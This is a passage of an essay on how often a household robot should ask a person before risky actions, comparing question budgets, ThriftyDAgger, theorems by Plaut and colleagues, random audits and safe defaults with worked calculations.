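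The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The robot handed over control because of unfamiliarity at a rate of 1.15% and because of risk at a rate of 0.79%. Each rate was close to its target, but together they came to almost twice the stated budget. At that ratio, a family that allowed two questions a day could get nearly four.

With both gates and human help available, the robot succeeded in all 20 final trials, compared with 18 without the risk gate and 12 without the novelty gate. In a user study, ten people looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, they found 33 pairs of cards on average, compared with 21 and 18 under two earlier methods. The robots also completed more tasks with fewer interruptions.

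These people couldn't rubber-stamp anything, because helping meant steering the robot by hand. The results are therefore encouraging for remote operators, but less so for a parent who can just say yes. The risk gate also measures whether the robot will finish its task, and a robot can put a lamp on its shelf while the pitcher falls off the table. The novelty gate is more promising for unlisted hazards, if the robot's sensors detect what is unusual. The simulated robot's input contained only the positions of its joints and the ring, so the gate could not have flagged a cable as unfamiliar.

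### A theorem about asking less and less

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied mathematically whether a robot could learn so much from its early questions that it hardly needs to ask later. In their model, an agent meets one situation after another and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

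Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about an ever smaller share of situations has regret approaching 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help predict the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks gets no help in most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over a long enough time the risks add up to near certainty.

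The second result is the opposite of the first, but it depends on added assumptions. Both the regret and the share of situations the agent asks about can approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks about some situations at random, and about any that are too different from those in which the mentor chose the action it is considering.

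"Approach zero" can mean very slowly. With the settings that produce the theorem, the chance of a random question is

1 ÷ T^(1 ÷ (4n + 2)),

where T is the total number of actions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. The invented robot performs 73,000 actions a year. For a robot that runs for one year, this gives a random question about 15% of actions if one feature is enough, or 31 questions a day. With ten features it gives 77%, or about 153 a day, and halving that share would take about four trillion times as many actions. The researchers chose these settings to prove what is possible in the long run, and a practical system would use others. But the theorem can't justify a budget of one question a day in a kitchen.

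An unlisted hazard tends to break the assumption about similar situations. If the camera can't see that the cable passes through the handle, the lamp looks the same as it did yesterday, when the answer was that the robot could move it.

The mentor also has a fixed policy, so the thousandth answer is as careful as the first. A real parent's answers may get worse with each question, and the agent would then learn from worse and worse examples. The guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so it would still hold for a parent who had approved everything from the start, but it would be worthless. Plaut and colleagues recognise that the guarantee depends on the mentor and argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to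 settings where an action can permanently change what happens later. In those settings, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time.

### From ten questions a day to one

The invented robot shows how a budget can help with one kind of hazard and hurt with another. Suppose that its designer raises the threshold so that it asks about one question a day instead of ten. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the hit rate on listed hazards falls from 90% to 60%. (The bell curves used earlier would give 64%, so 60% is slightly pessimistic.)

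Suppose also that the family refuses 5% of the hazardous actions put to it when there are ten questions a day, and 17% when there is one. These rates are only illustrations, borrowed from Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts and early in a session. If the robot always obeys a refusal, the share of listed hazards that the questions catch is

- 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% with ten questions a day, and
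- 0.60 × 0.17 = 10.2% with one.

The budget more than doubles the protection, even though the robot asks about fewer hazards.

Now take a hazard that nobody listed, and suppose that the robot's suspicion score carries no information about it. The robot then asks about such a hazard only as often as it asks about harmless actions. The questions catch

- 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% with ten questions a day, and
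- 0.005 × 0.17 = 0.085% with one.

This time the limit on questions removes two-thirds of the protection. The same refusal rates are probably too high here, because people find unfamiliar dangers harder to recognise, but lowering both rates by the same factor wouldn't change the comparison.

The general condition is simple. Let H₀ and H₁ be the shares of a given kind of hazard that the robot asks about before and after the budget, and R₀ and R₁ the shares of those that the family refuses. The budget catches more if H₁R₁ is greater than H₀R₀, or

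R₁ ÷ R₀ > H₀ ÷ H₁.

For the limit to catch more listed hazards, the family's refusal rate has to rise by a factor of more than 1.5, from 5% to above 7.5%. For hazards that the score can't detect at all, it has to rise by more than the factor by which the questions fell, which here means from 5% to above 50%. Because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%, a tenfold cut in questions can't improve protection against undetectable hazards if the family already refuses more than 10% of them, or against listed hazards if it already refuses more than two-thirds. A limit that helps a careless family would therefore reduce an attentive family's protection.

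Most hazards probably fall between those that are fully listed and those the robot cannot detect at all. The table uses the earlier bell curves for these partly detectable hazards.

| How well the score detects the hazard | Asked about, before and after | Rise in refusals needed to break even | Caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (d′ of 0) | 5%, 0.5% | 10 times | 0.25%, 0.085% |
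| Poorly (d′ of 1) | 26%, 5.7% | 4.5 times | 1.3%, 1.0% |
| Fairly well (d′ of 2) | 64%, 28% | 2.3 times | 3.2%, 4.8% |
| Listed hazard | 90%, 60% | 1.5 times | 4.5%, 10.2% |

When refusals rise from 5% to 17%, the budget raises the chance of catching a hazard if d′ is above about 1.4 and lowers it if d′ is below that. A budget can therefore help catch a hazard that is on nobody's list, as long as the robot finds it suspicious enough. Hazards that look ordinary to the robot become less likely to be caught.

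The budget of one question a day raises the chance of stopping a listed hazard by 5.7 percentage points and lowers the chance of stopping an undetectable one by 0.165 points. If every hazard fell into one of these two groups, the budget would reduce the total harm unless undetectable hazards caused more than 97% of it. The loss is small because the family stopped only 1 undetectable hazard in 400 even with ten questions a day. With one a day it stops about 1 in 1,200, and neither rate is high enough to be a safeguard.

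The rise from 5% to 17% is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from single sessions of computer work, and a family that gets one question a day will also have answered 50 after seven weeks. A separate reason to expect some improvement is that, with the strict threshold, 1 question in 84 concerns a real hazard, compared with 1 in 556 before. On the earlier assumptions about reading, checking a question then saves time overall if the harm would take up more than about 35 minutes, instead of almost four hours. A family that weighs effort against risk would then have enough reason, or almost enough, to read the questions just to avoid a broken pitcher, but one that says yes out of habit might not notice that more of the questions concern real hazards.

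### Can a budget leave room for unlisted hazards?

The designer could reserve some of the robot's questions for unfamiliar situations, as ThriftyDAgger does. Suppose the invented robot still averages one question a day but uses half of its questions for actions with a high suspicion score and half for the most unfamiliar ones. The hit rate on listed hazards falls from 60% to about 51%, so the questions catch 8.7% of them instead of 10.2%. In return, the questions catch about 0.6% of unlisted hazards if unfamiliarity picks them out poorly, with a d′ of 1, and 3.6% if the d′ is 2. Even with a d′ of 0.6, this robot would catch more unlisted hazards than the robot that asks ten questions a day.

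That trade may be less good in practice than it looks. A new mug is unfamiliar too, and in its first weeks a robot could use up the whole reserve on the family's crockery. The person also gets a vaguer question, such as "I haven't seen the table like this before. May I go on?", and may refuse less often than 17% of the time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) offers a partial remedy. When a robot asks a person to choose between two ways of doing a task, it also tells them which aspect to consider, such as how close a mug of coffee passes to somebody. The explanations improved what the robot learned, and the method helped most when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the robot can only point to an aspect it has already identified as uncertain, and a person told to consider the distance may overlook the cable.

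Random audits don't rely on any score. If the robot asked about one randomly chosen action a day, it would ask about 0.5% of all hazards, listed or not, and at a refusal rate of 17% the family would stop 0.085% of them. Such audits hardly protect the family that answers them, but they help find out what the robot misses, which is also why the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues includes random questions. One home would audit a hazardous action about once every 27 years on average, but 10,000 homes would audit about one a day. The robot's maker would do better to have trained staff review recorded video, with the families' consent, than to interrupt 10,000 families every day. The staff could also take as long as they needed, and a hazard they found in one home could go on the list for all the others.

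Another option is to exempt irreversible actions from the limit, so that the robot always asks before doing something it can't undo. But if only 5% of the invented robot's actions involve pouring, heating, cutting or throwing away, the exemption alone brings back ten questions a day, nearly all of them about harmless actions. It would be practical for perhaps a handful of actions a month, such as mixing cleaning products. It wouldn't cover lifting a lamp, which looks reversible until the pitcher falls. A flat prohibition takes less of the user's attention than an exemption. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has designated some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, that the automated reviewer should never approve. Users who want such an action have to leave the mode or do it themselves. A robot could likewise refuse to mix cleaning products, without ever asking.

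Safe defaults that need no answer seem by far the most promising approach to unlisted hazards. Besides lifting slowly and stopping at any resistance, the robot could first clear breakable things away from every lamp, including those it has no doubts about. Such habits would have to prevent only 1 in 400 undetectable hazards to match what ten questions a day achieve against them. Two extra seconds on each of 200 actions would add less than seven minutes to the robot's working day and take up nobody's attention.

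Defaults also make it easier to wait for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several AI agents that share one busy person, with separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering, and for delay. While a question waits, an agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer or look for the answer itself, withdrawing the question if it finds one. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since it loses less by waiting. In 864 invented cases, a policy that accounted for how the agents delayed one another had an average total penalty 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

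A kitchen robot could use the same approach. It could ask about the lamp, then wipe the rest of the table and look behind the pitcher from the other side while it waits for an answer. If it saw the cable, it could move the pitcher first and drop the question. This would also remove one chance for somebody to say yes without looking. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, so their model doesn't include the benefit of avoiding such mistakes.

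No single default is safe in every situation. Lifting slowly does not stop bleach and descaler from reacting in the same sink, and a robot should resolve any doubts about its route before it picks up a pot of hot water.
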